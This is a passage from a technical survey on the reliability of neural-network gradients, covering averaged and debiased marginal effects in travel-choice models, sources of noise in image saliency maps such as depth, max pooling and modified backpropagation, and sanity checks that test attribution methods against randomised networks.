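Averages over travellers were more trustworthy than individual values, and a little calculus explains why. If a cost is spread evenly between a and b and the other inputs stay fixed, the average derivative is

(1/(b − a)) · ∫ₐᵇ f′(x) dx = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

The average derivative between two costs depends only on the predictions at those costs. Suppose two networks both predict a 90% probability of driving at $5 and 10% at $25. In one network the probability falls steadily, and in the other it drops sharply at $8. Their derivatives differ at almost every cost, but both average −4 points per dollar. Training on observed choices constrains predictions, so it constrains this average much better than any single slope.

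The fine ripple described in the previous section has little effect on an average over the whole range, because it hardly changes the predictions at the two ends of that range. But an average over a few hundred travellers can still miss a steep change in the predictions between two observed costs, or give it too much weight.

Averaging over runs helps because the average curve falls gently if each network's curve drops steeply at a different cost. In Singapore, the averaged curve fell mostly between $5 and $20, which is plausible. Because differentiation is linear, the average of the networks' derivatives is also the exact derivative of their average prediction. It is therefore an accurate marginal effect for someone who uses all 100 networks together, but it may be far from the marginal effect in any one of them.

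Averaging the value of time needs more care because it is a ratio, and a few travellers with a denominator near zero can dominate the mean. The median is much less sensitive to them, which helps explain how one run could have a sensible median even though many of its individual values made no sense.

### What averaging leaves wrong

Averaging over runs cancels only the errors that differ between runs. At driving costs above $25, where the survey had few observations, the averaged curve still rose slightly with cost. At driving costs above $20, the averaged networks predicted that more expensive driving would make people less likely to take public transit, although the two are substitutes.

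In another example from the table, the networks predicted on average that a 1% rise in the cost of ride-hailing would lower the probability of walking by 2.4%. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of 7.6, the standard error of that mean is 0.76. The mean is therefore about three standard errors below zero, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain it. The error seems to be common to the networks, and training a thousand more would only give a more precise estimate of it.

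That standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from the survey sample. All 100 networks were trained on the same 5,050 answers, and a different sample of travellers could have shifted all their estimates in the same direction. To measure this, an analyst would have to retrain on resampled data as well as with new seeds.

Later studies found that medians can be unreasonable too. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a standard logit estimated the value of travel time at $12.64, while an off-the-shelf deep network gave negative median values for both car and transit. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) reports that, on New York City data, a fully connected network predicted about as well as a more structured model but gave unreasonable values of time.

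*Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports more encouraging medians, mostly similar in size to the logit's. But its summary excludes every traveller for whom higher cost or longer travel time made an option more attractive. The share of travellers remaining varied considerably between models, especially for car travel, so a good median there may partly reflect this exclusion.

Finite steps do not remove the problem either. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) tested the predictions of foundation models (large models trained in advance on broad data) by raising prices by 10%, 20% and 50%. For some options, the raw predicted demand rose after all three increases. Once the predictions were built into a choice model with a fixed structure, predicted demand for those options fell.

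### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

If the analyst already knows that demand should fall when the price rises, training can use that knowledge. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, a follow-up to the Singapore study with the same main title, added a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σₙ R(xₙ)

Here R(xₙ) is the penalty for traveller n, and λ sets its strength. They compared two forms of R. The sum form adds up the slopes that have the wrong sign, such as a positive effect of the cost of driving on the probability of driving. The norm form adds up the squares of all the slopes. They applied each form to the gradients of the probabilities, the utilities and the log-likelihood, which makes six penalties.

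The data were travel surveys from Chicago and London. Feng and colleagues measured success by strong regularity, the share of cases in which the probability of choosing an option fell when its own cost rose. They trained each network ten times, on samples of 10,000 and 1,000 trips. In a harder test, they trained on the cheaper trips and tested on the most expensive fifth. The table shows the results on test data for the sum penalty on probabilities. A log-likelihood closer to zero means better predictions.

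| Test | Strong regularity without penalty | With penalty | Log-likelihood without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 88.8% | 99.0% | −1,351.9 | −1,344.3 |
| London, 10,000 trips | 95.0% | 99.4% | −1,292.0 | −1,288.6 |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 66.4% | 98.5% | −375.1 | −367.9 |
| London, 1,000 trips | 90.4% | 99.9% | −322.6 | −328.8 |
| Chicago, expensive trips | 31.7% | 85.7% | −1,356.1 | −1,243.5 |
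| London, expensive trips | 18.5% | 96.8% | −1,137.9 | −1,110.4 |

The penalty helped most where data were scarce or the test trips differed from the training trips. It also improved the predictions in five of the six tests. The exception was the small London sample, where the sum penalty on utilities worked better, with a log-likelihood of −317.8 and a regularity of 99.2%.

On the large Chicago sample, the norm penalties lowered regularity from 88.8% to between 70.6% and 85.7%, depending on the gradient used. These penalties smooth the curve without taking the direction of the effect into account, so they shrink correct slopes along with incorrect ones, and a strong enough penalty makes the curve flat.

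A stricter approach builds the sign into the model. Feng and colleagues tested this with TasteNet, in which a small network chooses each traveller's coefficients for an otherwise linear model. Using an exponential function to force the cost coefficients to be negative gave 99.9% regularity on the large Chicago sample, but the log-likelihood was −1,439.7, well below the penalised deep network's. Using a ReLU gave only 42.6% regularity, because it lets coefficients get stuck at exactly zero. In *Fully data-driven but interpretable human behavioural modelling with differentiable discrete choice model*, Makinoshima, Mitomi and colleagues (2024) instead train a network whose utilities are formulas that a person can write down, and use automatic differentiation to compute the average marginal effects.

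A penalty on signs does not constrain the size of an elasticity, so two networks with perfect regularity can still give values that differ tenfold. The experiments penalised only the effect of an option's cost or travel time on that same option, so the same penalty would not directly correct the odd link between ride-hailing costs and walking. Once the analyst has imposed the sign, the network's negative slopes are no longer evidence that higher prices reduce demand.

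### Correcting an average with the prediction errors

Statisticians have a different remedy for readers who need only an average marginal effect. Let μ(x) be the true average outcome for people with inputs x, and let m be the fitted model. The obvious way to estimate the average derivative of μ is to use the average derivative of m. This estimate is usually biased because training optimizes m for prediction, which trades some distortion, such as curves that are too flat, for less noise.

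The debiased estimate adds a correction to each derivative:

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ∂ⱼm(xᵢ) − ∂ⱼ log p(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the observed outcome and p is the density of the inputs, which is high where observations are common. The factor ∂ⱼ log p measures how quickly the density changes as input j increases.

The correction works because of integration by parts. For any smooth function g whose product with the density vanishes at the extremes,

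E[∂ⱼg(X)] = −E[∂ⱼ log p(X) · g(X)]

where E is the average over the population. Now let g be μ − m, the model's error. The left side is the amount by which the model's average slope is wrong, which nobody can observe. The right side needs only the size of the error, and the residuals y − m(x) give a noisy but unbiased measurement of that.

For example, suppose x has a standard normal distribution and the outcome is 2x plus noise, but the network has learned 1.5x. The uncorrected average derivative is 1.5. For this distribution, ∂ log p = −x, so the correction is x times the residual, or x · (0.5x + noise). Its average is 0.5, because x² averages 1. Adding this to 1.5 gives 2, the true average derivative.

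In practice the analyst must also estimate ∂ⱼ log p. If that estimate is r, then the remaining bias, for estimates made on separate data, is

E[(∂ⱼ log p − r) · (μ − m)]

The bias comes from multiplying one estimate's error by the other's, so it is zero if either estimate is exact and small if both are fairly good. In the example, an estimate of −0.5x instead of −x would give a correction of 0.25 and a final answer of 1.75, which is still closer to the true value than the uncorrected 1.5.

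Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, set out the conditions for this method. The analyst should fit the model on one part of the data and compute the correction on another, rotating the parts so that every observation is used. The density must fall gradually to zero at the edges of the data. The inputs must vary continuously, so the method does not apply directly to a survey that offers only three fixed fares. The model's derivatives must also become accurate as the sample grows, so a network whose output ripples wildly can still spoil the estimate.

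In simulations with 18 settings, Klyne and Shah's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 87% of the time, and close to 95% of the time in most settings. They then used data on 9,915 people to estimate the effect of income on net financial assets, and got 0.46, about half the 0.93 from ordinary linear regression. Two other methods that allow for curved effects gave 0.39 and 0.27, so the estimates still differed by more than one would expect from their standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07.

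Estimating a density with many inputs is hard, and later methods avoid it. *De-Biased Machine Learning of Global and Local Parameters Using Regularized Riesz Representers* (2018) estimates the factor −∂ⱼ log p directly, and *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (2021) does so with a neural network. The network searches for the function α that minimises

E[α(X)² − 2 ∂ⱼα(X)]

This differs from the mean squared distance between α and −∂ⱼ log p only by a constant, by the integration formula above. The analyst therefore does not need to know the density, and automatic differentiation supplies ∂ⱼα. *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026), which develops this approach further, describes RieszNet as a network with shared layers followed by two branches, one for the outcome and one for the correction.

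Hines and Hines (2024), in *Automatic debiasing of neural networks via moment-constrained learning*, tested such networks on the price elasticity of petrol. They used the records of 3,640 American households but simulated the prices and purchases, so that they knew the true average. Over 200 random seeds, the correction reduced the mean absolute error from 0.692 to 0.428 for RieszNet and from 0.471 to 0.391 for their own method, MADNet. Most of the error remained in both cases. Hines and Hines also had difficulty reproducing RieszNet's published results, possibly because the learned correction, like the networks it is meant to repair, is sensitive to the learning rate and to when training stops.

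A debiased average estimates the marginal effect in the population, which can differ from the marginal effect in the network. In the example above, if a company sets prices with the network 1.5x, a regulator who asks how that model behaves should be told that its marginal effect is 1.5. The figure of 2 is correct for someone who wants to know how the outcome varies with x in the data. Debiasing the average also doesn't make the individual derivatives any more reliable.

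The debiased average may still reflect an association rather than a causal effect. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (Zhang, 2025) examines how much an unmeasured factor could change the result, with petrol prices and parental income as examples. Households in remote places, for instance, might face higher petrol prices and also drive more. Zhang assumes that knowing the hidden factor would change ∂ log p, where p is the density of the price given the other inputs, by at most γ. The causal effect can then differ from the debiased average by at most γ times the mean absolute error of the best possible predictions. More data would not shrink this margin, and the analyst needs knowledge from outside the data to judge how large γ might be.

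## Experiments on what makes image gradients noisy or clear

The transport networks had 25 inputs, so a planner could check their slopes one at a time. An image classifier has tens of thousands of inputs, and people usually judge its gradient by looking at a saliency map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical saliency map for a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many seem scattered at random.

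Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might matter to the network, making the map faithful but hard to read, or the derivatives might fluctuate so quickly that their values at one image are a poor guide to their values at very similar images. To test the second explanation, they moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical, and tracked the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal.

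This shows that the derivatives fluctuate, but not why. Other researchers have looked for the cause by changing the network's depth, pooling layers or training.

### Depth and shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied the effect of depth in untrained networks with a single input and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2.

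With one hidden layer, a rising input switches on one neuron after another, and each adds its weight to the derivative. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. Balduzzi and colleagues use the term "shattering" for what they saw with 24 layers, where the derivatives looked like white noise, so the value at one input did not help predict the value at the next.

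The explanation comes from counting paths. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output on which every neuron is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The gradients at two inputs are correlated only as far as the inputs share such paths. Suppose that in a layer of N neurons, half are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if by independent coin tosses. With the usual starting weights, which have variance 2/N, each extra layer multiplies

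the variance of the gradient by (N/2) · (2/N) = 1

the covariance between the two gradients by (N/4) · (2/N) = ½

After L layers, the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in ten million for 24. The coin-toss assumption describes typical pairs of inputs. Two almost identical images share more active neurons, so the correlation between their gradients is higher than 1/2ᴸ.

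Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 3/2, so the correlation becomes (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 for 10 layers. The correlation falls much more slowly if the network also rescales each neuron's values to a standard range (batch normalization) and multiplies each layer's own contribution by a factor β. It is then roughly proportional to 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. At the same depth without skip connections, the correlation is practically zero.

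The same pattern appeared in image networks with 2 to 50 layers. In networks without skip connections, the gradients for different photographs quickly lost their common structure as depth increased, but in networks with skip connections the structure was still visible at 50 layers.

These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Depth therefore explains why gradients are erratic at initialization, but the results don't show how much of the noise in a trained classifier's saliency map is left over from initialization.

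### Max pooling and high frequencies

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found a cause of noisy gradients that remains after training. They split each attribution map into frequencies. Low frequencies are variations over large areas, such as a bright patch over a dog's head, and high frequencies are variations from one pixel to the next. Across 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only run the model on altered images.

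Much of the difference came from max pooling. Suppose a derivative of 4 arrives at a patch of four values during the backward pass. Max pooling sends all of it to the largest value, giving (4, 0, 0, 0), while average pooling divides it equally, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). In the networks that Muzellec and colleagues examined, max pooling left a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy had similar jumps, so training had not caused them. Muzellec and colleagues then replaced both max pooling and the convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image with average pooling. The high-frequency content fell sharply, though some remained. Results were similar for VGG16.

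The checkerboard is part of the correct derivative, since a tiny change to a value that is not the largest has no effect on the maximum. To find out how much information it carries, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict the output for slightly altered images:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ · ∇f(x)

Removing the high frequencies from the gradient barely worsened these predictions. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself worsened them much more. The high frequencies therefore mattered little for the changes tested, but they would account for the whole first-order effect if δ followed the checkerboard exactly.

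Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images. To compute this score, they added pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the predicted probability rose, then removed pixels from the original image in the same order and recorded how quickly the probability fell. A second measure, μFidelity, is the correlation between the attributions of random sets of pixels and the drop in the prediction when those pixels are replaced. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on 1,280 other images.

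| Method | Faithfulness score | With filter | μFidelity | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The filter improved the score that Muzellec and colleagues had used to choose its cut-off, but it did not improve μFidelity. They argue that μFidelity gives higher scores to scattered maps, because random scattered pixels scored 0.31 and random smooth blobs only 0.14. They also found that other cut-offs would have raised μFidelity. So the best amount of filtering depends on the measure, and we can't tell from either measure which map is right.

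The filter helped less on a vision transformer, which has no max pooling. The filter's main practical advantage is speed. Computing filtered saliency maps for 100 images took 0.9 seconds, while the method with the highest faithfulness score, 0.41, took 626 seconds because it runs the model on many altered copies of each image.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

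SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is normal noise with standard deviation σ

They recommended setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. For 200 randomly chosen images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye, since nobody knew what the correct maps were.

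With enough copies, SmoothGrad has an exact mathematical meaning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, describe it as a convolution, a weighted average of the gradients around the image. Because the average of derivatives is the derivative of the average, it is also the gradient of a smoothed model, whose prediction for x is the average of f(x + ε) over the noise. (This is no longer true if one takes absolute values before averaging.)

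The smoothed model can be very different from the original. For example, the ripple 0.1 · sin(100x) has a slope as large as 10. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shrinks the ripple and its slope by a factor of more than 200,000, which is useful if the ripple is an accident of training. But averaging also changes derivatives that were not noisy. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a derivative of 0 at x = 2. With a standard deviation of 1, SmoothGrad gives 0.16, because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The original derivative correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in x, while SmoothGrad's value is the average sensitivity over a wider area.

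*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, by Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), uses shattering to explain the choice of noise level. With too little noise, the noisy copies of the image fall into only a few of the network's linear regions, so the fluctuations do not average out. With too much, the copies no longer resemble the image, and the map becomes irrelevant to it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as making attributions slightly less local but much clearer.

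Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20% of the range, Zhou and colleagues found that 12.62% of the pixel values in the noisy copies were invalid. Their method, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to pixels near the limits. If values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.22 for a value of 0.5, about 0.04 for 0.1, and zero for pure black. This avoids most of the out-of-range values, but the map now describes a model smoothed by amounts that vary between pixels and between images.

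### Training the network to model its data

Averaging leaves the network as it is, whereas training can change the gradient itself. Because adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients without affecting any prediction, Srinivas and Fleuret wondered why these gradients have any recognisable structure at all. Their hypothesis treats the logits as the logarithm of a probability density over images and classes:

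p(x, class i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the usual softmax probabilities, so this density is consistent with the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of log p(x | class i), which is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of that class. If the density for "dog" resembles the real distribution of dog photographs, the gradient should have dog-like structure.

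To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret used score matching, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

E[ Σⱼ ∂²zᵢ/∂xⱼ² + ½ · Σⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ)² ]

Minimising this penalty brings the logit gradient closer to the gradient of the true log-density, by the same integration by parts as in RieszNet's loss. The penalty can be computed without knowing the true gradient. For example, if x has a standard normal distribution and z = −ax²/2, the penalty is −a + a²/2. It is smallest at a = 1, where the slope of z is −x, which is also the slope of the true log-density.

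Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had the score-matching penalty, another had a penalty with the opposite effect (anti-score-matching), and a third had a penalty on the size of the gradient. To test the implicit densities, they started from random images, used gradient ascent to increase each logit, and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

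| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients were clearest with score matching or the size penalty, and noisiest with anti-score-matching. Anti-score-matching also lowered accuracy, so losing accuracy does not in itself make gradients clearer. With other penalty strengths, score matching lowered accuracy by less than 5.8 points, to 75.37%, and the second classifier recognised 85.64% of its images.

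These results support a link between the implicit density and the gradient's appearance, but two findings remain puzzling. The standard network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so a good density model cannot be the whole reason its gradients have structure. The size penalty also worked at least as well as score matching in the main experiment, although it does not directly train the network to model the data.

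### Robust networks and the data manifold

Adversarial training also produces clear gradients. It trains a network on images altered, within a small limit, to maximize the loss. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that the saliency maps of such networks are much sparser than those of standard networks and mainly follow the outlines of objects.

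Adversarial training also changed what the networks learned. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, a strong form of adversarial training reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 54.4%. Zhang and Zhu then changed the textures of the test photographs but kept the shapes. Of the photographs each network had classified correctly before, the standard network still got 7.3% right and the adversarially trained network 18.8%. A network trained on ordinary images to only about 60% accuracy got 7.2%, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference. The adversarially trained network depended more on shape. A map of outlines can therefore be faithful to the adversarially trained network, but it does not explain the standard one.

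Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect robustness to clear gradients through the data manifold. Small random noise u changes the output by about ∇f · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the mean square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise only moves the image off the manifold, the mean square is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the manifold. Dividing the second by the first gives

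‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

For small noise, a network is therefore relatively insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when most of its gradient lies along the manifold.

The example of the two identical temperature readings shows how a penalty on gradient size can produce this result. The data require only that the two slopes add up to 1. The smallest gradient with that sum is (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the diagonal where the data are. Projection also gave (0.5, 0.5) for a model that used only one reading, but a model trained with the penalty uses both, so (0.5, 0.5) is its true gradient.

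*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, by Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), measures how much of an attribution lies along the manifold by dividing the length of that part by the length of the whole. They generated some of their images with another network so that they would know the manifold exactly. In one set of digits, each image had 1,024 pixels but could vary in only 10 independent ways, so the fraction for a random attribution would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

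On all six datasets, the plain gradient's fraction was higher than chance but lower than those of SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Adversarial training raised the gradient's fraction on every dataset. High accuracy did not guarantee a high fraction, and during standard training the fraction fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

The manifold of natural images includes backgrounds as well as objects. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, which helps predict the label, from distractors, which do not. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only signal. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the ideal gradient does not highlight the background. But if dogs appear mostly on grass, the grass is part of the signal, and highlighting it is not a fault in the map. Srinivas and colleagues also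 warn that a network can be too robust or not robust enough, and that either affects its accuracy and its gradients.

### Modified backward passes

Some methods get clearer maps by changing the rules of the backward pass, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values at each ReLU.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, the derivatives of the logit at (2, 1.5) with respect to the hidden neurons are 1.5 and −2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −2 with 0 and returns (3, −1.5), while the true gradient is (1, −3.5). Because this removes the second neuron's contribution, x₁ wrongly appears to have a larger effect than x₂.

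Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but was the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same picture. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the failures of many modified backward passes to convergence, in which the backward signal becomes nearly the same whatever class it starts from. This can happen when a method keeps only positive contributions. For example, suppose each layer multiplies the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three layers, a starting signal of (1, 0) for "cat" becomes (14, 13) and one of (0, 1) for "dog" becomes (13, 14), so the two explanations are almost identical. Methods that use the true gradient do not have this problem.

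Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as the typical fault of these methods, since their maps can stay much the same when the network's weights are randomised. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped detect spurious correlations, so they can be useful even when their values are not marginal effects.

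Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose a gentler change. Leaving constant terms aside, they write a network as f(x) = W(x)x, where the weights W(x) depend on the input. Their explanation, the pullback, uses the weights at x and ignores how they change with x. This equals the gradient for ReLU and max pooling but can differ for smoother operations. For example, z · sigmoid(z) has a slope of 0.93 at z = 1, but its pullback is sigmoid(1), or 0.73.

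A soft pullback lets neurons in a ReLU network be partly on during the backward pass. If a neuron's input is a, the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the probability that a normal variable with mean a and standard deviation τ is positive. With τ = 0.6, the soft pullback for the two-neuron network at (2, 1.5) is (1.40, −3.10), which lies between the true gradient and (3, −1.5), the gradient with the second neuron off. It therefore partly accounts for the neighbouring region without running the network on noisy copies of the input.

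Satkiewicz and colleagues tested pullbacks on 1,000 photographs, using three architectures, four explanation procedures and five measures. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved the results in 46 of the 60 comparisons, worsened them in seven and made no clear difference in the other seven. The gains were less consistent on the transformer, where results improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and worsened in five.

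One of the largest gains was in Infidelity, which measures the error in using an attribution to predict how the output responds to changes in the image. For ResNet50, it fell from 83.3 with the plain gradient to 6.0 with the soft pullback. No vector predicts the effect of infinitesimal changes better than the true gradient, so the soft pullback must be better at predicting the effect of larger changes.

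Satkiewicz and colleagues produced their most striking pictures by moving the image several steps along the pullback. After ten steps towards "ostrich", photographs without an ostrich acquire recognisable necks, eyes and beaks, while the same procedure with gradients mostly adds noise. These pictures show what would make the image more ostrich-like to the network, but not why it made its original prediction. On ResNet50, the attributions from this procedure were more similar across classes than those from gradients (0.212 versus 0.002). They suggest that different classes may share visual features.

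### Whether a clearer map is more faithful

Goh and colleagues measured clarity and sensitivity separately. For clarity, they added up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the map. For sensitivity, they replaced the highest-scoring regions of the image with noise and recorded how fast the class score fell. Lower numbers are better on both measures. The table compares two baselines for integrated gradients.

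| Network and baseline | Noise in the map | Score remaining as regions are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, black image | 1.52 | 23.63 |
| DenseNet121, one random image | 1.62 | 21.51 |
| ResNet152, black image | 1.51 | 22.87 |
| ResNet152, one random image | 1.54 | 21.05 |

In both networks, the noisier map was better at finding the regions that the score depended on. The differences are modest, but they show that a clearer map can be less informative.

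A map can also look clear for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that the part of any attribution along the data manifold will have visible structure, but it need not highlight anything relevant to the prediction. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored 0.31 for faithfulness, well above the plain gradient's 0.18, even though it discards part of the calculation.

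Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of their four CIFAR-100 networks to choose unimportant pixels, replaced these pixels with the image's average colour, and tested the standard network on the results. It stayed more accurate when they chose pixels using the gradients of the score-matched network or the one with the size penalty than when they used its own gradients. The clearer gradients were better at finding pixels that mattered little to the standard network. But because they came from other networks, they could not reveal a fault that only the standard network had, such as a dependence on a watermark in the corner of the training photographs.

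## Tests against random networks, planted features and removed features

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained classifier relies on, so there is no known correct answer to check a saliency map against. Researchers therefore create situations in which they know part of the answer. They may erase what a network has learned and see whether the map changes, plant a feature that determines the label and see whether the map highlights it, or remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction changes.

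### Random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared the maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so a map that clearly outlines a bird may show only what is in the photograph.

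In their parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. If the two maps are alike, the method is insensitive to what the network learned and cannot help anyone debug the network. They randomised the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

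The label randomisation test breaks the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels, then trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its attribution maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to those labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
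|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer | The map changes | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The object's outline remains, but signs change | The object's outline remains, but signs change |

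Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

The randomisation test gives different results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depending on whether the analyst keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues found that pixel rankings by absolute value stayed similar after randomisation, but the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

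Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8). If the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, 1), gradient × input gives (0, 0, 2.7, 0.8). If the random network's gradient is (−1, 2, −2, 1), it gives (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8). Plotted as absolute values, both maps show two bright pixels on a black background, although the gradients are very different and the sign of the third pixel has flipped.

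In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication. Without it, the image maps looked random once three layers had random weights, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half that of the maps computed with it.

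The outline also disappeared when they moved from images to text, using BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the method multiplies each number by its derivative and adds up the products to get one score per word. Positive and negative products tend to cancel, which leaves little trace of the input. After randomisation, the typical similarity between the old and new scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. Integrated gradients' failure on images is therefore not a general property of the method.

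The plain gradient also reflects some of the image's structure. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs that use the pixel are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient shows edges even if the filter is random.

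### Why passing is not enough

A method can pass both tests and still be wrong about every pixel. Suppose someone computes the plain gradient and then moves each value to a different pixel, using the same shuffle for every image. The shuffled map changes when the weights or the training labels change, so the method passes, but it gives each pixel another pixel's score. The tests can still detect a method that ignores the network.

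Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the random-network test can also be misleading. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network that merely responds to ink could have the same map as a trained network, and the map could be correct for both. Photographs with a single centred object may have the same problem.

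To separate the two cases, they designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both were right 99% of the time. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and the network had to learn which kinds of object mattered. It was about 77% accurate.

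In the example maps from these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. Maps from random networks looked different. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld think the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient. They suspect that the test is too weak to separate most methods.

Their result shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model, but they judged the maps by eye, and it is easier for a map to highlight the right object than to give the right values. In the two-neuron network, guided backpropagation depends on the weights and still ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a failed test shows only that the network's architecture is enough to produce plausible maps for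 that combination of method and task.

### The dead salmon

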